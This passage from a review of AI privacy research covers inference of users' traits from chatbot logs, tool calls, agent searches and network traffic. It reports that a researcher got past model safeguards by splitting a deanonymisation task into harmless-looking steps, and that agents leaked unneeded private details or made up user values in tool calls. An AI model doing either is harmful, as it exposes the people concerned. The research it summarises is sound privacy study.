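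A zero-retention agreement binds only the provider that signed it. Anthropic's excludes third-party integrations, so an agent's tool servers may keep everything they receive. The customer may also keep the content of requests and responses if its monitoring software records it. An observer who sees a request during processing can infer as much from it as from a stored copy.

### Processing that the operator cannot read

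Encryption usually protects data on its way to a provider and on the provider's disks. OpenAI also offers customers control of their own encryption keys, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. But an ordinary server has to decrypt a request before a model can answer it, and someone who controls the server could read the request then.

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024, to prevent this. A phone first checks that a server is running software whose fingerprint Apple has listed in a public log. The phone then encrypts the request so that only servers with that software can open it, and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address. The server answers the request and then deletes it. The software has no general-purpose logging and no way for Apple's staff to log in remotely. Outside researchers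 can inspect the published software, which makes Apple's promise easier to check than an ordinary privacy policy.

This protects the content of requests from the operator and from anyone who later demands its logs. The protection depends on the hardware being secure and on researchers actually inspecting the software. The design suits single requests better than agents such as dots or Muse, which have to remember a task for days and work while the user's phone is off. Meta has said it will offer Muse users encryption that even the company cannot unlock, but TIME reported in October 2026 that it was not yet available.

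An agent also has to send readable arguments to its tools, so the tool servers would still receive their part of a task even if nobody at the assistant's company could read the conversation.

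## ChatGPT histories against search and watch histories of the same people

The studies of films, websites and phones can't show whether an assistant's log reveals more than the older records do, because they tested different people and scored the guesses differently. Zaman and Garimella avoided this problem by collecting ChatGPT histories, Google searches, YouTube searches and lists of YouTube videos watched from the same 212 people in India. These 212 were among 1,057 donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, most of whom gave only their ChatGPT histories.

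### The donors and the guessing

The donors were recruited through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each exported their complete ChatGPT history and stated their age and gender in a survey. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes the full pool of 1,252 people and 202,590 conversations, the oldest from December 2022. Two-thirds of the donors were men, but the share ranged from 77% in India to 45% in Brazil.

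Zaman and Garimella used only what the donors had typed, not ChatGPT's answers, and left out people with very few messages. A language model, Llama 3.3, flagged messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or background. It was meant to flag "I am a single mom of two", for example, but not "How do I pay my loan?" After filtering out these statements, Zaman and Garimella gave the same model the first 5% of a person's messages and had it guess the person's age group, gender and country, with a short reason each time. It repeated this with the first 10%, 15% and so on, up to the whole history.

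The researchers gave the model up to 20 tries at each answer, stopping as soon as a guess was right and counting that person as correctly classified. Picking one of the four age groups at random each time would produce at least one right guess for 99.7% of people. The model's guesses surely varied much less than random ones, but the rule could only raise its scores.

The model's scores, in weighted F1, were far above those for always giving the most common answer:

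| Attribute | Always guessing the most common answer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Age (four groups) | 0.23 | 0.84 |

The blind guess had only one try, so the gap between the two columns probably overstates how much the model learned from the messages.

### How much the country explains

Country was easy to infer partly because of language. The model recognised every Brazilian from their use of Portuguese, as anyone who glanced at the messages could have done.

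In this sample, a person's country is also a clue to their gender and age. Brazil had more women than men among its donors, and the other three countries had more men. Indian and Pakistani donors were mostly in their late teens or early twenties, while Brazilians and Nigerians were older. Based on Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's counts for the full pool, guessing "woman" for Brazilians and "man" for everyone else would score 0.65 for gender. Guessing the most common age group in each country would score 0.45 for age, although with three age groups instead of four.

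The model's scores of 0.90 and 0.84 are well above these, although it had up to 20 tries at each answer. Even so, some of the apparent inference from people's interests or style could come from recognising where they live. This would still be a privacy problem for the donors, but it would not help an observer whose users all came from one country.

### The first 5% of a history

For all three attributes, the model classified more than half of the donors correctly from the first 5% of their messages, the smallest portion it received. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which used the same donated data to study health disclosures and ChatGPT's stored memories, gives a median of 427 messages per person, so 5% is about 21 messages for the median donor.

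This result is uninformative for gender, because guessing "man" without reading any messages would have been right for 66% of the donors. It is more informative for age and country, where the most common answer was right for 40% and 43%. To identify a donor's country, the model needed the largest share of messages for Pakistanis, 22% on average, mainly because it confused them with Indians.

The researchers also stopped at the first correct guess, so they could not see whether the model would have changed its guess given more data.

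### What the filter left in

Zaman and Garimella state that the 1,057 donors, 84% of the pool, had no flagged messages. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that none of them had ever mentioned, for example, being a student or a parent. Zaman and Hoque describe a group of exactly the same size and make-up, chosen only for having long enough histories, and found personal health information in about a fifth of its conversations. It is more plausible that the researchers removed individual flagged messages and kept the donors who sent them.

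In the unfiltered corpus of 1.24 million messages, the model classified 34.5% as containing personal information. About a quarter of these concerned jobs or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, 12% mood or personality, 3.9% physical health, and 3.0% religion. Direct statements of age (1.5%) and gender (0.3%) were rare, so deleting them removes little of what people reveal. This breakdown is less certain than it looks, because the model was instructed to assume that users' questions concerned the users themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. It could therefore have treated a question about a parent's diabetes as evidence that the user had the disease.

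Zaman and Garimella deliberately used the same model to filter messages and to guess attributes. They argue that this gave the guesser no advantage, since the model had already classified every remaining message as not a disclosure. But the filter checked one message at a time for statements such as "I am a man", so it could easily let through a question about "my wife's visa". When asked to guess the user's gender, the same model would probably use the mention of a wife as a clue.

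The researchers accept that the filter was imperfect and that direct clues account for most of the correct guesses. Besides the language, these clues included currencies and questions about the JEE, an Indian entrance exam. Because of them, the experiment can't establish that style and topic alone reveal people's attributes. For someone deciding whether to release "anonymised" logs, though, it hardly matters whether such clues count as disclosure or inference.

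### Four records of 212 people

For the Indian donors, the researchers repeated the test on each of the four records and added religion, education, household income and vote in the 2024 national election. The scores are again weighted F1:

| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google Search | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched | Best record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.64 | ChatGPT |
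| Gender | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | Google and YouTube searches |
| Religion | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.81 | YouTube searches |
| Education | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 | ChatGPT |
| Income | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.59 | Google Search |
| Vote | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.33 | ChatGPT |

ChatGPT histories were the best source for inferring three attributes, and one of the two search histories was best for each of the other three. Zaman and Garimella suggest that age, education and politics come up in longer discussions, while people search repeatedly for the same practical information, such as a temple's opening times. Their explanation fits the table, but they did not test it.

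YouTube watch histories were the weakest source for inferring every attribute except religion, for which ChatGPT histories were slightly worse. A watch history only partly reflects what the donor chose, because YouTube recommends videos and plays some automatically, and several members of a household may share an account.

The gender scores overstate performance because 174 of the 212 people were men. Always answering "man" gives perfect recall for men and a precision of 174/212, or 0.82, so the F1 for men is 2 × 0.82 / 1.82 = 0.90. The F1 for women is zero. Weighted by group size, the average F1 is 0.82 × 0.90, or about 0.74. ChatGPT's score of 0.90 is only 0.16 higher than that, while a perfect score would be 0.26 higher.

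The weighted score also hides large differences in how many women the model found. Google and YouTube searches both scored 0.93, but the model recognised about 34 of the 38 women from their YouTube searches and only 25 from their Google searches. It recognised 21 from their ChatGPT histories. It recognised about 33 from the lists of videos they had watched, but with those lists it also mistook one man in seven for a woman.

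The religion scores need a similar check. About 80% of Indians are Hindu. If the donors had the same mix, answering "Hindu" every time would score 0.71, so ChatGPT's 0.79 would be a modest improvement over that baseline and YouTube's 0.92 a large one.

With 212 people, chance can move a score near 0.9 by about 0.04 in either direction, and a score near 0.6 by about 0.07. The gaps between ChatGPT and the search histories for gender and income could easily be due to chance. The 0.13 gap between YouTube searches and ChatGPT for religion is less likely to be. The scoring rule also makes the comparison less reliable, because it favours any record that made the model change its guess often.

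On average, the model first predicted gender correctly after 7% of the YouTube searches and 12% of the ChatGPT messages. The records differ in length, so these percentages don't show which source required fewer entries.

Zaman and Garimella conclude that ChatGPT logs are comparable to search histories for profiling people, but do not claim that they are uniformly more invasive. The table supports this for the attributes they tested. They did not compare how well the records reveal health or sexual orientation, and they withheld their data on caste because it is particularly sensitive.

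### Women in technical jobs, older users and fluent English

In the main sample, the model misclassified 95 of the 359 women (26%) as men in all 20 of its guesses for each, so a single guess per person would have misclassified at least that many women. It failed to identify only nine of the 698 men correctly.

The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations to find out why. When the model mistook a woman for a man, its explanation almost always mentioned technical subjects, often with the phrase "male-dominated". The model also tended to answer "man" when the messages were short or general. Zaman and Garimella warn that a language model's stated reasons are not always the real ones, but here the stated reasons match the mistakes.

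A preference for "man" is not irrational in a sample that is two-thirds male, since an observer who knew the proportions would also do well to answer "man" when unsure. It is less clear whether an interest in programming is good evidence of gender among these donors. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared how much men and women talked about each topic, and after they corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference for programming remained significant only in Brazil. However, the sample included just 50 women in Pakistan, so they could easily have missed a real difference there.

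The model was least accurate about the ages of older people. It was right at some point about only 21 of the 59 people aged 45 or over, and in explaining its guesses for the rest, it often treated modern software or job hunting as a sign of youth. Only nine of the 59 were 55 or older, so the study shows very little about how well a model would recognise pensioners.

The model also placed some Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain, with explanations such as a "Western-style education". Zaman and Garimella make this sound like the usual result for people with technical skills. By the study's scores, the model got the country wrong for about 130 of the 396 Nigerians and Pakistanis. It placed most of those 130 in the United States or Britain, but about 46 in India. The model could name any country, whereas an observer who knew that the donors came from only four would never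 have answered "United States" or "Britain".

Because of these errors, a woman who writes about Linux may keep her gender private but see advertisements meant for men, while a young man who does the same is easy to classify. An operator that used such guesses to decide who is an adult or who needs extra protection would repeatedly misjudge the same groups.

### A different sample, a better model

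The donors were young, used to computers and willing to sell their histories. Zaman and Garimella think inference may be easier for such people than for the general population. The donors' histories were also long and covered all kinds of subjects. Personal matters made up 55–64% of conversations in each country, according to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, so an account used only for work could reveal less about home life.

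The researchers used a compressed version of Llama 3.3, which was released in December 2024. Better models released since then would probably pick up more clues, but they might also refuse to guess, as some are trained to do. An observer in late 2026 could therefore infer more or less than these scores suggest.

### Reddit comments as a starting point

The method comes from Staab and colleagues, who in 2023 gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes of the users. GPT-4 was the most accurate. It was right 85.5% of the time overall, and 98% of the time for sex, 86% for location and 63% for income. The researchers estimated that using the models cost a hundredth as much as using human labellers and took far less time.

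The 85.5% comes from an easier test than the one using the donated histories. Staab and colleagues had no survey, so they labeled the profiles by reading them and kept only the labels they were fairly sure of. Someone whose comments contained no clues to their income had no income label, so the model could not be marked wrong on it. The donors' survey answers cover everyone, including people whose messages contain no clues.

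The Reddit study was also an early test of anonymisation. GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right after a commercial tool had removed the places, dates, ages, organisations and similar details it found. The tool reduced accuracy most, by 41 percentage points, when the comments stated an attribute openly, and by only eight points for the attributes that human readers had found hardest to work out.

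*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) summarises research that has since extended such inference to personality. A profile can also become more complete over repeated conversations. The larger change in 2026 was that models could search the web and identify the person behind the profile.

### From a transcript to a name

In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked people about using AI at work, after removing some identifying details. These interviews are closer to an assistant's log than Reddit comments are, since each is a conversation with a model.

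Within weeks, Li used ordinary models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, in some cases identifying the interviewee (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026). The models' safeguards did not prevent this, because Li split the task into steps that each looked harmless.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the process. Their agent summarised what a text revealed about its writer, searched the web for people who fitted, and checked the candidates against the text. It named 11 of 33 scientists from the same interviews, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. They also tested the agent on 338 Hacker News users who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. After they removed the links and names, it identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, at one to four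 dollars each. They note that people who link their own accounts are easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

Most interviewees are much harder to identify than published scientists. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's attack to all 1,250 interviews and found 53 traceable to a person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) found 43 after several rounds of checking. These counts are 3–4% of the interviews. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the matches because the real names are not public.

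Wen and Li therefore built a test with known answers. They took 822 people who had answered questions under their own names on Reddit, collected facts from web pages those people had linked to, and had a model write an interview based on the facts. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The five best set-ups, two of which used models that anyone can download, correctly named 47–48% of the people. Without web search, three models identified 15–28% from what they had learned in training.

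Those rates would be far too high for ordinary users of an assistant, because everyone in the test had a public web page and the interviews were made from it. The experiment is more informative about which defences work. When Wen and Li masked the names of places, organisations and other entities in interviews that at least one model had solved, at least one model still solved 85% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, although some models treated the contradictions as transcript errors.

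An attacker can also discard weak guesses. When Wen and Li kept only the names that a model had marked as high-confidence, the share that were correct rose from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six best set-ups. This makes the attack more practical on a large collection of logs, where an attacker may be content to identify a few people reliably.

In another part of the test, instructing the models to respect privacy reduced their accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. The search service would have received the clues about the person in those queries, whatever the model answered.

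An assistant can reveal private information about its user in the same way when it writes to someone on the user's behalf. *InferPriv* (2026) tests this by giving a model a single outgoing message, without the user's stored memories or the original task, and asking for up to three guesses about the user's private attributes. The guesses must go beyond what the message requests. If the Vienna traveller's assistant asked a restaurant for a step-free entrance, guessing "needs a step-free entrance" would not count, and the model would have to work out whether the reason was a wheelchair, a bad knee or a pram.

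## Tool calls as seen by the services that receive them

A tool server receives an agent's calls without the conversation that led to them. Duan and colleagues built PrivacyTrace to measure what an observer could infer from the calls alone. It contains 4,000 simulated tasks in which an agent made 67,950 calls to real tools on 25 MCP servers.

Each call is a record with four parts: the server's address, the tool's name and published description, the arguments, and the result or error message. The records preserve the order of the calls but have no timestamps. They also omit the agent's internal reasoning, unless the agent sends some of it to a tool. For example, BioMCP, a server for biomedical searches, has an argument called "thought" that contains such reasoning.

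### A thousand invented users

Duan and colleagues created 1,000 fictional adults because using real users' calls would have raised privacy problems. They generated 100,000 candidates, had a model discard the impossible ones, and weighted the rest so that the sample would match official statistics for 26 countries. For example, if 40% of the weighted candidates had a degree and the target was 20%, the method would multiply the graduates' weights by 0.5 and everyone else's by 1.33. It would then do the same for the next statistic and repeat the cycle until all the statistics matched closely.

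Each person had 17 attributes. Four were invented identifiers: a name, an email address, a phone number and a government ID number. The other 13 were age, sex, ethnicity, citizenship, current location, birthplace, education, income, relationship status, religion, occupation, and one physical and one mental health condition, either of which could be "none".

Every user had one task in each of four domains: travel, health, shopping and career learning. A language model read the user's full profile and wrote a plausible task for that person. The same model then played the user in a conversation with the agent. The agent had access only to that conversation and to all the tools in the domain. It made an average of 17 tool calls per task.

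The observer, also a language model, received the calls and had to make one guess for each of the 17 attributes. Most of the scoring was strict. For example, a location needed the right city and country, and an unclear answer counted as wrong. However, an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. For the prior baseline, the model received only the list of attributes.

### Four or five attributes out of 17

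| What the observer saw | Correct guesses | Attributes per user, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | 17.97% | 3.1 |
| All calls from one task | 26.25% | 4.5 |
| All calls from four linked tasks | 32.77% | 5.6 |

With one task, the observer therefore got about 1.4 more attributes right than by guessing blindly, and with four tasks, about 2.5 more. These percentages are far below the scores for ChatGPT histories, but the tests are too different to compare, because Zaman and Garimella's model had up to 20 tries at each answer and did not have to guess phone numbers.

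The identifiers lower the average considerably. Of 16,000 guesses at them, 35 were correct: 34 names and one phone number. For the other 13 attributes, the observer with one task was right about 34% of the time, and the blind guesses would have been right about 24% of the time, assuming they got no identifiers right.

The observer with one task guessed citizenship correctly in 57.7% of cases, religion in 50.0%, ethnicity in 49.9% and current location in 38.4%. The calls clearly helped with citizenship. About 27% of adults in the 26 countries live in China, so always answering "Chinese" would be right for roughly that share of users.

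The results for religion and ethnicity are harder to interpret because both depend heavily on country. An observer who infers that someone lives in Indonesia can answer "Muslim" and usually be right, even if none of the calls related to religion. The 50.0% includes such guesses as well as any based on evidence like a halal search.

Another of the researchers' tests supports this explanation. They first asked the model to name only the attributes for which it found evidence in the calls. It chose about three of the 17 per task and got 45.9% of them right, so an observer who acted only on these guesses would still have been wrong more than half the time. The researchers then gave the model these guesses, without the calls, and had it guess the remaining attributes. It got 21.8% of those right, compared with 18.5% for blind guesses at the same attributes, so a few guesses about a person made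 others slightly easier.

Accuracy also varied by domain, at 31.9% for shopping, 28.3% for travel, 23.3% for health and 21.6% for career learning. Duan and colleagues attribute the differences to the locations, products and budgets that some kinds of task require. The health figure covers all 17 attributes, so it does not mean that health tasks reveal little about people's health.

The choice of model made little difference. Four models from different companies scored between 25.3% and 28.3%. The cheapest model cost $46 for all 4,000 tasks, or about one cent per task, so cost would not stop a tool server from profiling its users.

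### One server or all of them

Each task included visible calls to between two and three servers on average. Guesses from one server's calls were right 24.2% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 26.25% for whole tasks, because a task that used five servers counts five times in the per-server average but only once in the per-task average.

Duan and colleagues therefore recalculated all the scores with the same weighting. Blind guesses scored 17.95%, guesses from one server's calls 24.24%, and guesses from the whole task 27.33%. A single server's calls thus gave about two-thirds of the improvement over blind guessing that the whole task gave. The most revealing servers provided geocoding (turning addresses into coordinates), flight search, web search, weather and the time. Most of these require the user's location or destination.

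Linking each user's four tasks raised accuracy from 26.25% to 32.77%, largely because one of the four was a shopping task. The shopping tasks of the same 1,000 users scored 31.9% on their own, so adding the other three tasks raised accuracy by less than one point. Linking might help more if a user had many tasks in the most revealing domains, but PrivacyTrace did not include such users.

Guesses were generally more accurate for tasks with more calls. Accuracy was 20.9% for tasks with one to five calls and 29.3% for those with 21 to 40. It fell to 27.4% for tasks with more than 40 calls, but there were only 101 of these. Duan and colleagues did not vary the number of calls within the same task, so the difference could come from the kinds of task that need many calls.

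### Arguments, results and the order of calls

Duan and colleagues also hid parts of the record from the observer to find out which parts it was using:

| What the observer saw | Correct guesses | Attributes per user, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | 17.97% | 3.1 |
| Tools and their order | 14.53% | 2.5 |
| Tools, order and results | 24.54% | 4.2 |
| Tools, order and arguments | 27.71% | 4.7 |
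| Everything | 26.25% | 4.5 |

Arguments were the most useful part of the tool calls for inferring user attributes. An observer who saw them without the results did slightly better than one who saw everything, perhaps because some results did not fit the user and distracted the model. Results repeat much of the arguments' content. For example, a weather forecast for Vienna includes the name of the city. The 24.54% figure therefore doesn't measure what results add beyond the arguments, and a log that omits arguments but keeps results would give little protection.

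The score for tools and their order is odd because it is below the prior baseline, and an ideal observer would do no worse with extra information, since it could ignore anything useless. The prompt may partly explain this. In 55 tasks the record was empty, because the agent had made no calls or the researchers had filtered them all out. The model was right 13.9% of the time on these tasks, although it had no more information than the blind guesser. The researchers asked the blind guesser for the most likely values, but asked the model to read a record of calls. That difference alone might explain a drop of about four points, although 55 tasks are few.

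This model seems to have learned almost nothing about these users from the names and order of their tools. The default logging fields described earlier, which omit arguments and results, would protect real users well if the same were true of them, but there are several reasons not to assume it is.

The studies of installed apps inferred attributes from which apps a person had. PrivacyTrace removed much of this kind of variation, because every user had exactly one task in each of the same four domains. Someone who asks an agent about medicines every week would look the same as someone who never does. The model also wrote each task from only a random quarter of the domain's tools, so some of the variation in tool use was probably random.

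Nobody trained a classifier on these records either, though one might find patterns that a language model misses. The researchers did not test timing, which was among the best evidence of personality in phone records. The 14.53% result therefore applies only to one model reading the names and order of general-purpose tools. Metadata with more specific tool names, longer histories or exact times could reveal more.

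### How the tasks were written

The weakest part of PrivacyTrace is that the model that wrote the tasks was given the full profiles. For a retired Hindu teacher, it might well have written a shopping task typical of retired people, Hindus or teachers, and another model could then infer those attributes from the same stereotypes. Real people also buy printer ink and book ordinary hotels, so their tasks may reveal less.

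In the main test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the tasks, played the user, ran the agent and guessed the attributes. The other three models scored similarly, so the results do not depend on quirks of that model. They could still depend on stereotypes that all four models share.

Some of the correct guesses probably repeated facts stated in the calls. The task writer had instructions to leave out identifiers and sensitive facts unrelated to the task, but it could include relevant ones. For example, a user with diabetes could ask for help with it, and the agent could then search for "diabetes". Zaman and Garimella had tried to filter out such statements. Duan and colleagues did not, so their scores measure what an observer could learn from the calls, whether stated or inferred.

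Other features of the design could make the scores too low. A real user may give an agent hundreds of tasks, and a real observer could skip uncertain attributes or concentrate on a single one, such as pregnancy. The researchers acknowledge that matching population statistics does not make behaviour realistic, and they recommend tests with real users who have agreed to take part. They also suggest defences, including obscuring queries and keeping sessions separate, but did not test any.

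### Recovering the request

An observer may find it easier to work out what a user wants than who the user is. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a tool server could reconstruct the user's original request. The test used ToolACE, a synthetic dataset with 1,043 dialogues in which an agent calls tools.

The method uses a language model to guess the purpose of each call in turn from the tool's name and description, refine the guess using the call's arguments, and check it against the result. After the last call, the model combines these guesses into one statement of what the user wanted. Three other models judged whether this statement matched the original request.

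The guesses matched in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on which of six models made them. With a simpler prompt, the share was about 17 points lower on average. The best scores are much higher than any in PrivacyTrace, but the task is easier. When a tool that lists a country's languages is called with Brazil as its argument, the request is almost explicit, but the call reveals very little about the person who made the request.

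Yao and colleagues also removed each of the three kinds of evidence in turn, and the share of matches fell by 14 to 22 percentage points each time. Without the arguments, the model also recovered far fewer of the names in the request. In the Brazilian example, it could still infer from the result that the user was asking about a country where people might speak Portuguese, but could not name the country.

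The tool's name and description therefore helped infer the user's request, though they had not helped infer attributes in PrivacyTrace. This makes sense because a tool's name describes a job that many kinds of people need done. However, each removal also took out a step of the method, so some of the loss may come from less careful reasoning.

Sometimes a request does reveal an attribute. In one example, a user asked for a diet suited to high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes, and the agent included all three conditions in the tool call's arguments, so the server could read them without inferring anything. The agent's second call also gave an age of 45, a weight and a height, none of which appear in the request as Yao and colleagues quote it. If the agent made up these values to fill required fields, a server that stored them would have a false record of the user.

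The disclosure is harder for the user to notice when a request for normal blood pressure values is followed by one for low-sodium recipes. Neither call mentions an illness, but together they suggest someone managing high blood pressure. Yao and colleagues gave this as an illustration and did not measure how often such guesses are right. Only 204 of ToolACE's 11,300 dialogues contain the word "health", and some of those are about the environment. Yao and colleagues' test also gave the server all the calls in a task, which in practice would often go to different companies.

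### Searches that reveal more together

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an observer can learn by combining the web searches of a research agent that also reads a company's private documents. The observer, such as a search provider, sees the searches in order but none of the documents or answers.

In one example, an agent searches for how much online traffic grew in 2020 at Lee's Market, an invented company. It finds the answer, 15%, in a private document. To answer the next question, it has to find something else connected with 15%, so it includes that number in a web search. Someone who sees all the searches can guess that the company's traffic grew by 15%, even though no single search reveals it.

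The researchers created 1,001 chains of questions like this. Another model, the observer, then read the agent's searches and tried to state private facts from the documents or answer questions about them. They counted a leak if at least one of the observer's statements or answers was fully or partly right. By this measure, six models leaked in 10% to 43% of chains. The rates were 2% to 15% when the observer had to state a fact completely correctly without being given a question.

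Several defences worked to different degrees. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Version | Chains fully solved | Chains with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| With an instruction to protect privacy | 44.5% | 25.5% |
| With names from private documents removed from searches | 48.8% | 11.6% |
| Trained only to answer correctly | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to answer correctly and not leak | 58.1% | 6.5% |
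| The same, with all named entities removed from searches | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training only for correct answers made the agent search more and leak more. The privacy training penalised searches that leaked either on their own or when combined with earlier ones. When only the first kind was penalised, the agent leaked in 15.1% of chains, compared with 6.5% when both were. This is fairly direct evidence that checking searches a few at a time misses some leaks.

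After the privacy training, the agent still made more searches than the original model, but it named the company in 17% of them instead of 43%. Instructions were less dependable. They cut Gemma4-31B's leak rate from 9.7% to 1.9% but had no effect on another model.

The exact rates depend on the observer and judge. When Gurung and colleagues replaced both with a stronger model, Opus 4.7, on 100 chains, the privacy-trained agent's rate rose from 7.3% to 14.3%. The questions also encouraged leaks, because the researchers discarded any that a model could search for without using the private detail. The private facts belonged to three companies, so the rates don't measure how often searches would reveal a person's religion or illness. But an observer can also combine searches to infer personal facts, as the AOL release showed with searches people had typed themselves.

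### Sending more than the task needs

Services receive some information they don't need. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the hospital's name and street address to a weather service that needs only the city.

Websites can receive unnecessary details about a user through an agent's clicks as well as its words. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) had agents shop on Amazon and eBay for invented users. Each of the 180 tasks contained personal details, some of which the researchers had labelled irrelevant. For instance, one user needed glucose test strips and also mentioned a divorce. The researchers used two agent frameworks and three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs, and had another model check the runs for actions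 that revealed the irrelevant details.

Roh and colleagues conclude that agents reveal about five times more through clicks and scrolling than through typed text. That ratio comes from details revealed outright on Amazon by GPT-4o with the Browser-Use framework. Adding the details it only implied, and its results on eBay, gives a different picture:

| Site | How the detail appeared | Typed | Clicked or scrolled |
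|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Outright | 182 | 905 |
| Amazon | Implied | 325 | 45 |
| eBay | Outright | 58 | 28 |
| eBay | Implied | 62 | 58 |

With one framework, actions revealed less than twice as much as text in total on Amazon, and text revealed more on eBay. With the other framework, AutoGen, clicks revealed far more than text on both sites. Filtering only what an agent types would therefore miss a lot, but the difference between actions and text depends on the site and the framework.

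Many of these details were not sensitive. According to Roh and colleagues, the models mostly kept unnecessary health information out of their searches but included product preferences. One detail labelled irrelevant was the user's request for test strips with Bluetooth. Clicking on such a product looks more like good service than a privacy failure. The high counts therefore do not measure how much sensitive information the models exposed.

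The worst single case came from a small, ten-prompt check of commercial products. Perplexity's browser, Comet, pasted a forwarded email about childhood abuse into a therapist directory's search box. ChatGPT Atlas and Brave's agent sent nothing irrelevant in the same check. The main experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents might do better.

Tests of tool arguments suggest that the problem persists. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) gave four recent models 120 tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. On ordinary tasks, the models sent 84% of the values they should have withheld or asked the user about, while completing nearly all the tasks. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on business tasks and found that many unnecessary disclosures were in support tickets and notes handing work to another team. In tickets, the agents included about half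 of the private facts they should have left out.

A "notes" field accepts free text, so an agent can put anything in it without causing an error. Fu and Fu cite Shayesteh and Wilson's finding that 37% of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's custom GPTs had at least one loosely defined text field. A tool's developer can therefore collect extra information by providing a "notes" field, without asking for anything in particular.

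Telling agents to be careful has mixed effects. In Li and Xu's test of three older models on 20 tasks, 81–88% of calls contained unnecessary sensitive data, and instructions reduced this to 36–76%. Roh and colleagues found that a warning against using irrelevant information made one agent reveal more, although they tried it with only 13 users. In Fu and Fu's tests, a privacy instruction nearly eliminated unauthorised disclosures, but the agents then completed only 55–87% of ordinary tasks.

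Checking each call before it leaves the agent worked better. ArguShield checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether the tool should have it. It then sends the value, removes it or asks the user. This reduced unauthorised disclosures on ordinary tasks from 84% to 9% and kept task success at 97%, assuming that users approve every necessary request. ToolMinimize can also rewrite a value, such as by replacing the hospital's address with "New York, NY". In tests on 307 calls, it cut Li and Xu's own measure of privacy cost by 81–92% without making any call invalid.

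Neither tool can remove a sensitive detail that the task requires. The Vienna traveller's restaurant search has to include "halal", and the transit request has to specify a step-free route. Each value comes from the user's request and goes to a service that needs it, so Fu and Fu's rules would allow it.

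## Agent traffic as seen by network operators

A network operator, such as an internet provider or an employer, cannot read an agent's encrypted arguments and results, but it can see the time, size and direction of each packet. It can usually also see the domain name of every site the agent contacts, because a computer normally sends that name unencrypted when it looks up the site's IP address and again when it sets up the encrypted connection. The rest of the URL, including any search phrase, and the page itself stay hidden.

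If the Vienna traveller's agent ran on a laptop, the operator would see the names of a calendar, a map service, a transit company and a museum. None of these would suggest that the traveller eats halal food or has trouble with stairs. But if the agent also opened restaurant websites, some of their names might include "halal". If the agent ran in a data centre, as dots and Muse do, the operator would see only a connection to OpenAI or Meta. Some people run an agent on their own machine to keep their requests from an AI company, but this reveals more to their internet provider.

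A VPN, which sends all traffic through another company's servers, hides the domain names from the internet provider but not from the VPN company. An employer that manages the computer can still see the names, because logs on the computer itself can record which program looked up which name. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding agents that staff use without permission, notes that captured traffic does not show which program or user sent it.

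### From a list of sites to the request

Jeong and colleagues studied research agents, which break a request into smaller questions, search the web for each and write a report. An agent visited 70 to 140 domains for a single request, whereas the median Firefox user in Mozilla's study visited 34 in two weeks. The upper figure comes from an agent whose logs also included advertising and tracking services.

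The researchers took requests from public collections used for testing search engines and ran them through the agents. They then showed GPT-4o five example lists of domains, each with the request behind it, and had it write the likely request behind another list. In one of the examples, the user had asked about traditional Swahili dishes, and the sites included africageographic.com, ukuri.travel and linguafonica.com.

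Another model compared each guess with the real request and scored it from 0 to 1 on four aspects. For the main set of 20 requests, the averages were 0.77 for the user's goal (such as comparing or planning), 0.74 for the type of source, 0.64 for the level of detail and 0.52 for the subject itself. Jeong and colleagues summarise this as recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in a request, which covers only the two highest scores. The average was 0.42 when a model judged whether the guess and the request amounted to the same task. In the judge's instructions, scores of 0.4 and below meant "only loosely connected". For two other agents, which browsed less widely, the same-task score was below 0.25.

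These scores also have no baseline, and even a poor guess would score above zero. When the observer saw only 2% of the domains (one or two sites), the guesses still scored 0.35 for the goal and 0.41 for the type of source. An observer with the full list would probably learn roughly what a request was about but often miss its exact subject.

Adding the time of each visit gave no consistent gain. The same-task score rose from 0.42 to 0.46, but the score for the user's goal fell from 0.77 to 0.73, and with 20 requests such small changes could be due to chance. Full page addresses, which encryption hides from the operator, raised the same-task score to 0.60. Jeong and colleagues tested timing only when recovering requests. To infer attributes, they gave the model a list of domains without times, so the experiment can't show whether an agent's schedule reveals as much as a phone's did.

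### Thirty-five invented users

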